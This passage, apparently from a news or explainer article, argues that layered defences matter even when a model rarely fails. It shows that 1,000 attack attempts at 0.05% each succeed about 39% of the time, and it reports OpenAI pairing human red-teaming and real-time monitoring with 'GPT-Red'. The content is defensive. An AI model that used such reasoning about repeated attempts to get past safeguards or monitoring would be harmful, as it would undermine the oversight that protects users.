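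Other defences are still useful even when a model's failure rate is very low. If each attempt has an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI says it will keep using human red-teaming, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside GPT-Red. Monitoring could help because 1,000 attempts from one account are much easier to notice than a single well-written prompt.
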